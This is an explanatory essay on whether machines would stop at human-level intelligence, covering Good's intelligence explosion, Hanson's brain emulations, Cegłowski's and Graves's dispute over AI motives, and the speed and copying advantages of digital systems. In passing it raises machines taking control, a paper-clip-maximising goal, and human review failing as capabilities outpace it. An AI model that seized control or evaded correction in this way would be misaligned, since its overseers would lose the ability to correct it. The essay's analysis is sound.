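# Is human-level intelligence a natural stopping point for machines?

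## What "human level" means and what a stopping point would be

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have measured machines against the human mind since the field began, and many of the largest AI companies now aim to build a machine that can do most of the mental work a person can do. Whether machines would stay at that level is a separate question. Some people expect a machine that thinks like a person to tire, lose its temper and want things for itself. Others regard those weaknesses as accidents of biology that engineers can leave out. Some also think machines may level off near human level for other reasons, such as a shortage of material to learn from.

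### Early statements of the question

Alan Turing (1951) expected machines to continue past the human level. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, a talk for BBC radio, he described how computers might learn and improve. He concluded that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this conclusion in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments.

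In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

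This argument starts from a machine already far above the human level, so it cannot show by itself that machines would get past that level. Good addressed that step in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because people can already make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good granted that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. The doubling is a guess, and much of the later dispute is about whether going far beyond the human level takes only somewhat more of whatever got the machine there.

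### Definitions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because present models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. By this definition, a machine reaches human level when enough of its weaker abilities catch up with the median person's, and by then its stronger abilities are well above that level.

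Their standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. An ASI must outperform, on virtually all tasks, hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more, and people with unlimited tools could match a superintelligence by building one. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not qualify because each exceeds people in only one domain.

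Those bars are far apart. A machine as good as human experts in every field would be well above AGI and well short of ASI, so a forecast that machines will level off "near humans" is vague unless the forecaster says which humans.

Genewein and colleagues ground both definitions in a measure of general intelligence called the Legg-Hutter score, after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. A task's weight is 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, so each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real system, but it gives meaning to the idea that intelligence runs along a continuum. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects that idea because he denies that intelligence has a single scale.

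### Performance and design

Human level is a standard of performance, however a machine achieves it. Human-like design is a standard of mechanism, which a machine meets when it works internally like the human mind or brain. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, complain that discussions of "human intelligence" in AI often lump problem-solving ability together with the rest of human psychology. Their examples of the field's stated goals show how easily this happens. In 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon titled the report on their General Problem Solver "GPS, A program that simulates human thought", which is a claim about mechanism. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson described the goal as machines that can do every job people do for pay, and such machines need not work like people internally.

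Chess shows that a machine can match human results without working the way people do. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the machine evaluated 200 million positions a second on 32 processors. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two a second. Kasparov chose good moves from far less search, so Deep Blue matched his play by a different method. It was also unaffected by the lack of sleep or loss of nerve that can make a champion play worse. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory leaves open whether a machine so unlike people could match them across most tasks.

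Good wrote that many chess ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine that works by routine might look imaginative even to its own programmer. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use chess programs to argue that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. If they are right, proving that machines lack some inner property of ours, such as consciousness, would not establish a limit on what machines can do.

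### Three routes to a human-level machine

How much a machine's makeup resembles a human's depends on how it is built. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, sorts minds by origin into those copied from an existing mind, those that evolved and those that someone designed. The main ways to build a human-level machine are to copy a brain, to build on principles of the mind, or to train a system on tasks and on what people have produced.

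Copying a brain means whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Good estimated that, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons of a brain and a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a hundred million pounds, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed.

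A brain emulation would carry over more of a person than any other kind of machine, including memories, moods, attachments and probably the fear of death, because all of these are part of how that person's brain behaves. Yampolskiy notes that the same person acts very differently under stress, in pain or without sleep. A fully faithful emulation would have to reproduce those changes too. Its builders might try to edit them out, but they would need to understand the brain well enough to know what else the edit would damage.

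The older research tradition builds machines on principles of the mind. It includes the General Problem Solver and later "cognitive architectures" such as ACT-R and Soar, which are programs that implement a theory of human thinking. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought that man would probably construct it "in his own image". Machines would design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. So in his view, any human weakness in the design could be temporary.

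A machine of this sort has the human traits that its builders wrote into the theory, plus any that are inseparable from them. If the theory of memory includes forgetting, the machine forgets. Dietrich and colleagues expect many more human traits than these. They argue that the ability to register stress underlies even the most basic psychologies, including those of bacteria, so a machine with a human-like psychology would be able to suffer, even over futures it only imagined, and would probably fear death. But they concede that nobody knows how human-like the psychology of a generally intelligent system needs to be.

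Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, which are less brain-like than their name suggests. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the researchers who revived such networks in the 1980s used a simplified model of the neuron from 1943, and that there is still no convincing evidence that brains use back-propagation, the procedure most networks use to correct their errors. Developers first train a large network to predict material that people produced, mostly text. They then fine-tune it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages, which often use artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the prediction stage, or more.

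This training could pass on anything that leaves a trace in the text, including human concepts, human mistakes, and the ways people express anger, weariness or ambition. The text doesn't contain the writer's tired body, so a model can write like an exhausted person although nothing in it is depleted. It is much less clear whether learning to express a motive can give a model something that works like one. Training on tasks should, at least in principle, make a model less humanlike, because it rewards whatever succeeds, including methods that no person would use.

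### Three meanings of "stopping point"

The claim that machines will stop at the human level can mean that no possible mind could go further, that particular methods plateau there, or that imitating humans holds machines back. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

Physics and mathematics limit every possible mind. On the Legg-Hutter scale, a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, and real machines can only approach its score. Such a limit would stop machines at the human level only if it were close to the level humans evolved to reach, and AlphaGo has shown that, in Go at least, the limit is not that close.

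Yampolskiy describes human minds as a tiny and very uniform patch in an infinite space of possible minds. To prove that the space is infinite, he takes a mind with a favourite number, copies it with the next number up, and repeats the step forever. Every mind in that series is equally intelligent, so the proof does not show that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours. Human minds may be a small sample of what is possible and still be near the top of the range.

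A plateau of methods is a more modest claim. Progress could stall because current methods run out of something they need, such as human-written text, or because each further gain costs too much. The stall would last until somebody found another method, which might take months or decades, so a forecaster has to estimate how long the plateau will last as well as how high it will be. Progress could also stall before machines reach human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, which produces models that stop learning when training ends, will not reach that level without additions such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use.

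An inherited constraint is a human limit that a machine has because its builders modelled it on people, copied it from them or trained it on their work. An emulation might need rest, for example, while a machine of another design did not, so a rival developer could avoid the constraint by taking a different route. Such a constraint would stop machines in general only if every workable route led to it. Sleep, emotional instability and self-directed motives would meet that condition only if intelligence required them or at least always came with them.

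The answer also depends on whether "machine" means a single system or many working together. Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for collectives of AIs. Software can be copied exactly and can run faster on better hardware. In their view, millions of AGIs, each no cleverer than a person but running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to the step from AGI to ASI. Individual machines could therefore stop at the human level while collectives went beyond it, although they describe the behaviour of such collectives as poorly understood.

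### Why the answer matters for risk

Any plan for keeping AI safe depends on assumptions about how capable the machines will be and for how long. Suppose a company relies on staff to read what its systems produce and correct the systems when they go wrong. This works while the staff can follow the work. The company has time to find and fix the failures in this review if machines stay near human level for twenty years, but if they pass through in a year, the plan may stop working before anyone has learned to carry it out well. Good's condition for his last invention, that it be docile enough to explain how to control it, would then have to hold for the first machine to pass human level.

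Mistaken beliefs about which human weaknesses a machine has could do similar damage. An operator who expects a machine to tire, or to show distress before it fails, may wait for a warning that never comes. One who wrongly assumes that a machine has no motives of its own may leave out safeguards against its acting on them.

The pace could be fast even if no single machine improved. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is 11.25, which they round down). They stress that each factor is uncertain. If that rate held, a developer that could run a thousand human-level machines could run a million three years later.

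## The view that a human-like machine would have human weaknesses

A million human-level machines would get much less done if each of them tired after an hour or two, became discouraged or wanted to do something else. Several writers have given reasons to expect such weaknesses, though they do not form a school. The economist Robin Hanson expects them in machines that copy a human brain. The computer scientists David Gelernter and Melanie Mitchell both argue that feeling is part of what makes people intelligent, and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that a very clever mind would stay on task. None of them numbered their premises, so any such list is a reconstruction, but it helps show which premises they hold only tentatively or leave unsaid.

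### Copying a brain

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy that runs on whole brain emulations, which he calls ems. His reasons for expecting ems to have human weaknesses come to this:

1. An em behaves as the original brain would, because it reproduces that brain's signals.
2. Brains tire, want leisure and grow inflexible partly because of how they process signals, and not only because of the bodies they run.
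3. The people who make ems will not understand brains well enough to take these traits out and keep the abilities they want.
4. So ems will tire, want leisure and grow inflexible.

The ignorance in premise 3 also makes emulation attractive. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares a brain to an old program that somebody wants to run on a new computer. A programmer could study the program and write a new one that does the same things. Or he could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the program runs even if nobody understands it. An engineer who copied a brain that way would get a working mind without learning which parts do what.

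Hanson takes his figures for rest from research on people. He says mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) on the blog Slate Star Codex. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6% and takes six minutes to recover from, so breaks fill roughly a tenth of the working day. The typical em runs at a thousand times human speed, so a six-minute break lasts about a third of a second by an outside clock. Somebody still has to pay for the hardware used during the break, but no customer would notice the wait.

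Alexander adds that emulations may need sleep. He thinks the need is built into the brain and that an emulation would probably be faithful enough to keep it. He also describes how a hospital could work around this. It lets an emulated surgeon have one good night's sleep, saves a copy, and starts that copy at the beginning of each shift. When the copy gets tired, it finishes the operation, the hospital deletes it, and a fresh copy takes the next patient. No copy remembers earlier shifts, so this suits only work in which nothing carries over from one day to the next.

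Hanson expects short-lived copies of this kind, which he calls spurs, to do most em work. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Ending a spur after its task gets rid of its tiredness, but he grants that it also loses the chance to learn from the task.

Mental ageing is harder to avoid. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems that adapt, become inflexible as they adjust to particular circumstances, so an em eventually cannot compete with younger ones and has to retire. He expects this within a few subjective centuries (centuries as the em experiences them), although in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy he estimated a useful career of perhaps one century. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a century in about five weeks.

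This explanation of ageing depends little on whether a machine copies the human brain. If complex adaptive systems in general become less flexible with experience, a machine of a different design might too, provided it kept learning. That premise is very uncertain, because Hanson is generalising from brains and other existing systems to machines that nobody has built.

Hanson thinks ems could lose some human traits. They need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, since they have no natural bodies, though they would still tire mentally. Engineers might also weaken the inclinations to art, sex and parenting, and enlarge or shrink particular regions of the brain. But Hanson expects only a limited set of such tweaks, and he thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. Sex would probably keep some of its appeal even though ems do not need it to reproduce.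 *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, describes ems as still seeking intimacy and good company in their free time. Hanson expects the traits that support social life, and those that people share with most mammals, to last longest, which would put sleep and fear among the last to disappear.

An em, or brain emulation, has the weaknesses of the particular person it was copied from, so an easier way for employers to avoid bad temper and idleness would be to copy someone unusually steady. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people. He expects these workers to be conscientious, calm workaholics who get up early and work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day.

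Some critics doubt that brains could be copied or edited as Hanson supposes. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, Bruiger (2018) argues that nobody could copy a brain perfectly, because a simulation follows somebody's model of the brain and no model of a natural thing can ever be proved complete. The same is true of every scientific model, including those that work well enough, so his argument does not rule out ems. But a flawed copy might lack some human weaknesses and have new ones instead.

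Participants in an Extropy mailing list discussion called *Critical take on The Age of Em* argued about whether anyone could edit an ageing mind. One side compared it to old software, which programmers try to renew by reorganising the code, with limited success. The other side pointed to brain-machine interfaces, which can bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord with a few hundred electrodes and still move a limb, so engineers can separate some of the brain's functions without access to every cell. But the command to move a limb is a clear signal with a clear destination, and it is much less obvious that tiredness or low spirits have a part of their own that engineers could bypass.

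The better reply to Hanson's argument is that, even if it is correct, it applies only to ems, which are copies of human brains. A critic at Econlib (2016) complains that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly treats ems as just as human as anyone else. Hanson's conclusion about fatigue and leisure depends on that assumption. A network trained on text does not reproduce the signals in anybody's brain, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to tire. Hanson thought ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human level, but so far trained networks lead the field and nobody has emulated a human brain.

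These weaknesses would not keep ems, as a group, at the human level either. In Hanson's scenario, ems take breaks, enjoy leisure and retire, but they still displace people from most jobs while the world economy doubles every few weeks.

### Weaknesses that do useful work

Gelernter's argument would apply to machines that are not copies of a particular person. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Lost in the Woods* (2007), an MIT Technology Review essay, he arranges human thought on a scale from high mental focus to low. At the top, a person can keep premises and a goal in mind and decide what to think next, as when following a proof. Further down, people rely less on reasoning and more on remembered cases, which is how Gelernter explains common sense. Below that, their minds wander, as they might while looking out of a window. At the bottom, one thought sets off another without any control until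 they are dreaming. He cites a finding from psychology that people begin to dream before they fall asleep. Most people move down this scale during the day as they get tired.

Gelernter thinks creativity depends on the lower part of the line, where emotions are stronger. On his account, an emotion works as a compressed label for a memory, like a bar code. He writes E(m) for the emotion that a memory m produces in a particular person. Two memories that look nothing alike can have the same value of E, and one may then call up the other. He suggests that Shakespeare compared a person to a summer's day because both made him feel the same way. The compression has to lose information, because if every memory had its own emotion, no two memories could be linked this way.

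Mitchell (2021) reaches a similar view in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, drawing on research on the brain and body. She criticises the idea of a "pure intelligence" free of emotion, irrationality and the need to eat and sleep. Neuroscientists have found rich connections between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control sensing and movement. Psychologists and linguists have argued that many abstract concepts rest on bodily ones, citing physical metaphors such as grasping an idea. Mitchell concludes that human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and she says it is "not at all clear" that anyone can separate them.

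Put together, the two make a case like this:

1. A human-level machine must be able to do things such as find analogies and use common sense.
2. People do these things partly by means of emotion, wandering attention and bodily experience.
3. Nothing that lacked those traits could do them as well.
4. So a human-level machine must have those traits, along with the trouble they cause.

Nearly all the evidence is for premise 2, and its strength varies. Gelernter calls his account a "prescientific theory" and supports it mainly with everyday experience of growing tired. He claims only that shared emotion explains some analogies, perhaps many. Mitchell can draw on much more research, but it is about people. It shows that human thinking is closely tied to the body, but not whether another kind of thinking could do without one. Mitchell herself lists as an open question how far emotions, biases,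 goals and embodiment can be separated. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises a talk she gave on the subject, makes the milder claim that intelligence is difficult to understand unless one sees the brain as part of a body in an environment. That could be true even if a bodiless machine could be just as intelligent.

Gelernter himself gives the best reply to his argument. He considers it hugely unlikely that anyone will build a conscious mind out of software, but he is sure that an unconscious intelligence is possible, and he writes that "simulated emotions will do" for that. To find analogies the way he describes, a machine needs labels on its memories and a way to match them. A label that marks a memory as sad need not slow the machine down. Gelernter describes melancholy as partly a bodily listlessness, and he holds that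 no mind without a body like ours could feel it as we do. A machine's attention might also wander without anything like tiredness. People lose focus in the evening whether or not they want new ideas, but a programmer could lower a machine's focus for an hour and then raise it again.

This separation would fail if a trait's useful and harmful parts were the same thing. In some theories, emotion is a control system that interrupts one task for a more urgent one. A machine with such a system would sometimes interrupt itself at a bad moment, so the reply works better for Gelernter's bar codes than it would for fear.

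Bruiger also thinks these traits have a function, but in his view it is to maintain the body. He argues that feelings, daydreams and gut reactions all relate to the body's needs, and that most of a person's daily routine, including sleep, is spent looking after it. He describes pain as the brain's message to itself to protect damaged tissue while it heals. On that account, a machine with no tissue to protect has no use for pain. But Bruiger thinks a truly autonomous AI would need a body and have its own priorities, such as survival, while a machine that remained a tool would have only its makers' priorities. Whether a trait is necessary may therefore depend on what people want the machine for.

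The progress of AI since 2021 counts against premise 3, at least in its broadest form. That year, Mitchell compared deep neural networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data without acting on the world, and judged AI systems still far from people's general abilities in reading and answering questions. Genewein and colleagues report that models of that broad kind, which have no bodies that need food or rest, now beat people at many tasks, although they fail at others. Someone who shared Mitchell's view could answer that the models learn from text by people who did have bodies and feelings, and so pick up what those people learned through embodiment. That may well be right, but a machine that can learn this from text does not need the traits that produced it.

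The argument is stronger for skills that people rarely put into words. Mitchell quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is easier to make a computer do well on adult intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Perhaps a machine can learn those skills only with a body, but it would not follow that the body has to get tired or that the machine has to have bad moods.

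Anyone who defends this argument therefore has to show, for each trait, that nothing else could serve the same function. Even a successful defence would not quite establish that machines will have human weaknesses, because a developer could leave out a necessary trait and build a machine that could not do some of the things people do. Progress could level off below human level just as easily as it could produce a human-level machine with human weaknesses.

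### Complex minds and complex motives

Cegłowski's case is broader and looser. He made it in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and then published on his website, Idle Words. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a machine might quickly improve itself far past the human level and pursue some goal at humanity's expense. Bostrom's argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Cegłowski does not believe it, and his reasons suggest this argument:

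1. A human-level machine would have a complex mind.
2. Complex minds are likely to have complex motives.
3. Complex motives include some that get in the way of work, such as boredom, idleness or despair.
4. So a human-level machine would probably be hard to keep at its work, and a cleverer one might be harder.

Cegłowski states premise 2 directly, and adds that complex motives may be part of what it means to be intelligent. For premise 3 he offers examples, most of them jokes. In the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, a robot learns that its purpose is to pass the butter and stares at its hands in despair. Bostrom's best-known imaginary machine turns everything it can reach into paper clips, but Cegłowski thinks such a machine would be more likely to write poems about paper clips or pick fights on a paper clip forum. He also describes a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent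 his days smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. He says an AI might similarly use its great powers of persuasion to get people to bring it brownies.

The second half of the conclusion comes from his remarks on the word "intelligence". He argues that since nobody can define it except by pointing to people, nobody knows whether it is a quantity that can keep increasing. Human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and anything much smarter might be crippled by despair or lost in contemplation. If so, the human level would be something like a natural stopping point, because the drawbacks of going beyond it would outweigh the gains.

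Cegłowski's examples are one roommate and one cartoon robot. He offers no measurements, and he says only that the trade-off might be true for all anyone knows. He compares the study of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy, when researchers could not tell good clues from misleading ones. One of his own clues, which he says may be a false lead, is that all intelligent creatures sleep and dream. His main aim is to show that Bostrom was wrong to assume a brilliant machine would be driven, and for that he needs only the possibility that it would be idle. His examples don't show that human-level machines will probably be idle or unhappy.

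The roommate example is also hard to reconcile with Cegłowski's rejection of the orthogonality thesis. If a brilliant man can care about almost nothing but a video game, then great intelligence does not determine what a mind will want. A brilliant machine could therefore want to work, or want to make paper clips.

Matthew Graves answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Graves agrees that high intelligence probably requires a complex understanding of the world and of how to get things done in it, but he argues that the goals can still be simple. A corporation may need elaborate planning to pursue the simple aim of maximising its net present value. Likewise, a machine that ranks its plans by how many paper clips it expects from each will choose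 building a factory over writing a poem, however well somebody argues for the poem.

The corporation is an awkward example, since it consists of people with complex motives. It still shows that a complex organisation can have a simple goal, which is enough to answer the claim that complexity must spread to goals. But Graves, like Cegłowski, is mostly describing what could happen, and the example doesn't show that simple goals are likely.

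His answer to the roommate is stronger because it gives a reason to expect one outcome over the other. Companies can make money from systems that solve more kinds of problem, faster and more reliably, but they have no such incentive to build a machine that only plays World of Warcraft. Graves adds that maximisation is easier to specify than laziness, since the standard mathematics of economics and AI describes agents that maximise something. This point applies better to an agent whose designers write down its goal than to a language model, which learns much of its behaviour from human text. But developers also train language models on tasks, where an idle model would score badly. They would keep the models that did the work, much as Hanson's employers would copy the hardest workers.

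Cegłowski treats idleness as a likely flaw in intelligent machines, but Graves is not reassured, because he doubts that machines will be unambitious by default. He thinks engineers might avoid the disasters that Bostrom describes if they could build machines with limited ambitions, so he wants researchers to work out how to do that.

Graves does not discuss the suggested trade-off. His closest point is that people who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost all demanding mental tasks. That is weak evidence against a trade-off within the human range, though being able to do a task is different from being willing to do it. It is not evidence either way about minds well above that range. The trade-off remains only a possibility unless someone finds that drive or stability falls as ability rises, among people or from one AI model to the next.

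Cegłowski suggests that machines might share another human limit, a long childhood. Even the cleverest people begin life helpless and need years of experience, and more intelligent animals take longer to develop. He concludes that people might have to look after an AI for decades before it was capable of much.

Graves replies that a machine can learn from far more experience than any person could have. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years will have had 100,000 visits. He estimates that Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people every 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. This comparison doesn't account for how much is learned from each case, but a doctor would have to learn about 2,500 times as much from each patient to make up the difference.

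The remaining part of Cegłowski's argument depends on the kind of complexity an artificial mind would have. Even if he is right that complex minds have complex motives, a system could balance hundreds of objectives, and revise them every day, without anything resembling boredom or despair. Graves makes the related point that complex or unstable goals need not be humane. A machine with complicated but alien motives might be as hard to keep working as Cegłowski's roommate, and its operators would be less likely to recognise what was wrong.

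## The view that human limits come from biology and evolution

Many researchers think the human mind is a poor guide to minds in general, though Cegłowski treats it as one when he suspects that a much cleverer mind might be lost in despair. They argue that people tire, forget and think slowly because of limits set by skulls, food and nerve cells, and that engineers, who work with none of these, have no reason to stop where evolution did. Muehlhauser wrote in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) that human ability "is not a natural plateau for intelligence", and he blamed its present level on accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through the birth canal.

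### What limited the brain

On this view, human intelligence is limited by the space and energy available to the brain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a brain with about a hundred billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections, which have to fit inside the skull and run on about 20 watts. That is a little over 400 kilocalories a day, or about a fifth of what many adults eat. An ancestor with a brain twice the size would have had to find the extra food every day, even when food was scarce. Her babies' heads would also have had to pass through a pelvis narrow enough for walking upright.

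Natural selection worked within this budget and without foresight. It keeps whatever variation leaves more descendants at the time, so it cannot favor a worse design now because it would lead to a better one later. Nerve cells send signals slowly, by letting charged atoms through their membranes, and no animal has evolved wires to replace them.

Engineers face limits too, such as cost, heat and what chip factories can make, but these differ from the limits on brains. A computer can fill a warehouse, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as fifty million brains. This comparison shows how little the brain's energy limit constrains machines, and also how little power a brain uses. Genewein and colleagues concede that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation.

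The argument also holds only if these quantities affect how well a mind works. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites studies in which larger brains correlate with higher intelligence among rats, among people and across species. These correlations don't prove that size causes the difference. But if size does help all the way from mice to people, anyone who thinks it stops helping just above the human level needs to explain why.

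If all this is right, the human level is just the level one species reached under its particular constraints. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound on intelligence. The width of a pelvis has nothing to do with how intelligent a mind could be, so the limit on human intelligence would match the limit on intelligence in general only by coincidence. That makes a hard stop at the human level unlikely, though it doesn't show how difficult it is to go further.

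### Clock speeds and thinking speeds

Writers who take this view often compare parts of the brain with parts of a computer. Carlsmith takes the two speed comparisons below from chapter 3 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

| | Human brain | Computer hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest switching | Some hundreds of firings a second | About 2 billion clock ticks a second | About ten million |
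| Fastest signals | Some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second (light) | About a million |
| Power | About 20 watts | About a gigawatt for a very large data centre | Fifty million |

Muehlhauser puts the second ratio at four million because he assumes that axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at only 75 metres a second.

A computer whose clock ticks ten million times as fast as a neuron fires would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because a tick and a firing are different amounts of work. In one tick, a simple processor might add two numbers, while a neuron fires after combining signals from a thousand or more others, and billions of neurons do this at once. If each of the brain's hundred trillion connections passed on one signal a second, there would still be 50,000 signals for every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock. A computer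 may therefore need a huge number of operations for each step of thought, which would cancel much of the advantage of its faster clock.

Nobody knows how many operations a machine mind would need, so we can't work out from a computer's clock speed alone how fast a mind would run on it. Sotala reports an estimate that a brain emulation would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second to match the speed of a living brain, while estimates for a mind of some other design go as low as 10¹¹. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would run an emulation at normal human speed if the lowest figure for emulations is right, and ten million times slower if the highest is. If a mind needs only 10¹¹, the same computer would run it ten million times faster than a person.

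Faster parts help with work that has many steps in a row. Muehlhauser cites an old estimate that the brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred consecutive steps. A neuron that fires 200 times a second needs half a second for a hundred firings, so people who recognise a face at a glance must be using very many neurons and very few steps. A computer can carry out billions of steps in half a second, each using the result of the one before. This is one reason machines passed people at arithmetic so long ago.

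Speed is also different from intelligence. Walsh (2016), adapting a remark by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, says in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers likewise does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence in his argument. Extra speed can still be very useful, and Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than a rival gets more than an extra month of thinking every year.

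### The advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. A digital system can receive and send information faster, process it faster and hold more of it in working memory. It can move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share what they learn afterwards. Today's language models can already read several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet.

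The ability to be copied may be the most important advantage machines have over people. Sotala notes that a person takes two or three decades to become productive, and that American parents spend more than $200,000 on raising a child to eighteen. A copy of a trained machine is productive at once and costs only as much as the hardware that runs it. Identical copies can also combine their learning directly. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, so a thousand copies can average their adjustments and each benefit from what all of them have learned. Two surgeons, by contrast, have to put their experience into words to share it, and much of it is lost.

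Sotala counts boredom, mental fatigue, procrastination and burnout as human handicaps. He thinks a brain emulation might escape them by using rested copies, like the surgeon in Alexander's example, or by having its brain state edited, while the designers of another kind of machine might never build boredom in. He thinks machines might also avoid some human errors of judgement. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, people tend to answer an easier question, such as how fast it has been growing. People with higher general intelligence are less prone to some biases, so Sotala suspects that limited computing capacity is a partial cause. A machine with spare capacity could work on the harder question. It is less clear that a network trained on human writing would do so, since it may learn the human shortcut.

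Some of these advantages are more certain than others. Copying a machine or running it faster requires only hardware, but to remove a bias or add a new mental faculty, somebody, or the machine itself, must understand how the mind works. Sotala accepts that this may be slow if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. Engineers still understand little of what happens inside large neural networks, so for now the case for machines passing people is stronger when it relies on speed and copying.

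### One machine worker and a thousand copies

A machine no more able than a person could still do much more work if it ran faster and was copied. Suppose it is exactly as able as one person who works 40 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so a machine that never stops does the work of 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If it had to sleep for a third of the time, it would still do the work of 2.8. At ten times human speed, the nonstop machine does the work of 42 people, and a thousand such copies do the work of 42,000, provided the work divides perfectly among them.

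Some work nearly does. A thousand copies can mark a thousand exams or answer a thousand customers without waiting for one another. A single long project is different, because some steps need the results of others. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out the effect. If workers can share a fraction *f* of a job, then *n* workers finish it faster than one by a factor of

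1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

Suppose the copies can share 95% of a project. For a thousand copies, the formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. Together they do the work of about 824 people, not 42,000. A million copies would raise this only to about 840, because one copy must still do the other 5%, which takes just as long as before.

If the same project would take one person 4,200 weeks, or about eighty years, a single machine would finish it in 100 weeks and a thousand copies in just over five. A human organisation would need 210 weeks for the indivisible 5% alone, however many people it hired. It can add more minds, as Sotala observes, but it cannot make each of them think faster. So on work that doesn't divide, the machines' lead over a very large organisation comes from their speed and long hours.

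If the project also includes a medical trial that lasts a year, the five weeks become 57. Neither speed nor copying shortens the trial, and Genewein and colleagues count experiments that nobody can simulate accurately as one of the limits on any superintelligence. Sotala notes, however, that people who get more processors often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner, and the larger problem may be easier to divide among the processors.

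All these figures measure the amount of work, and they assume that one worker could do the job given enough time. But forty-two thousand people of ordinary ability may never find a proof that needs one exceptional mathematician. Machines would probably have to become more able, as well as more numerous, to get past that sort of obstacle.

### Improving the method that built the machine

Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than any person would follow within decades of the first human-level machine. He calls a method of building intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it and the improved method produces more intelligent systems. If engineers reach the human level by an extendible method, improving that method will produce a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. He allows that something might prevent this, such as a war or a decision to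 stop.

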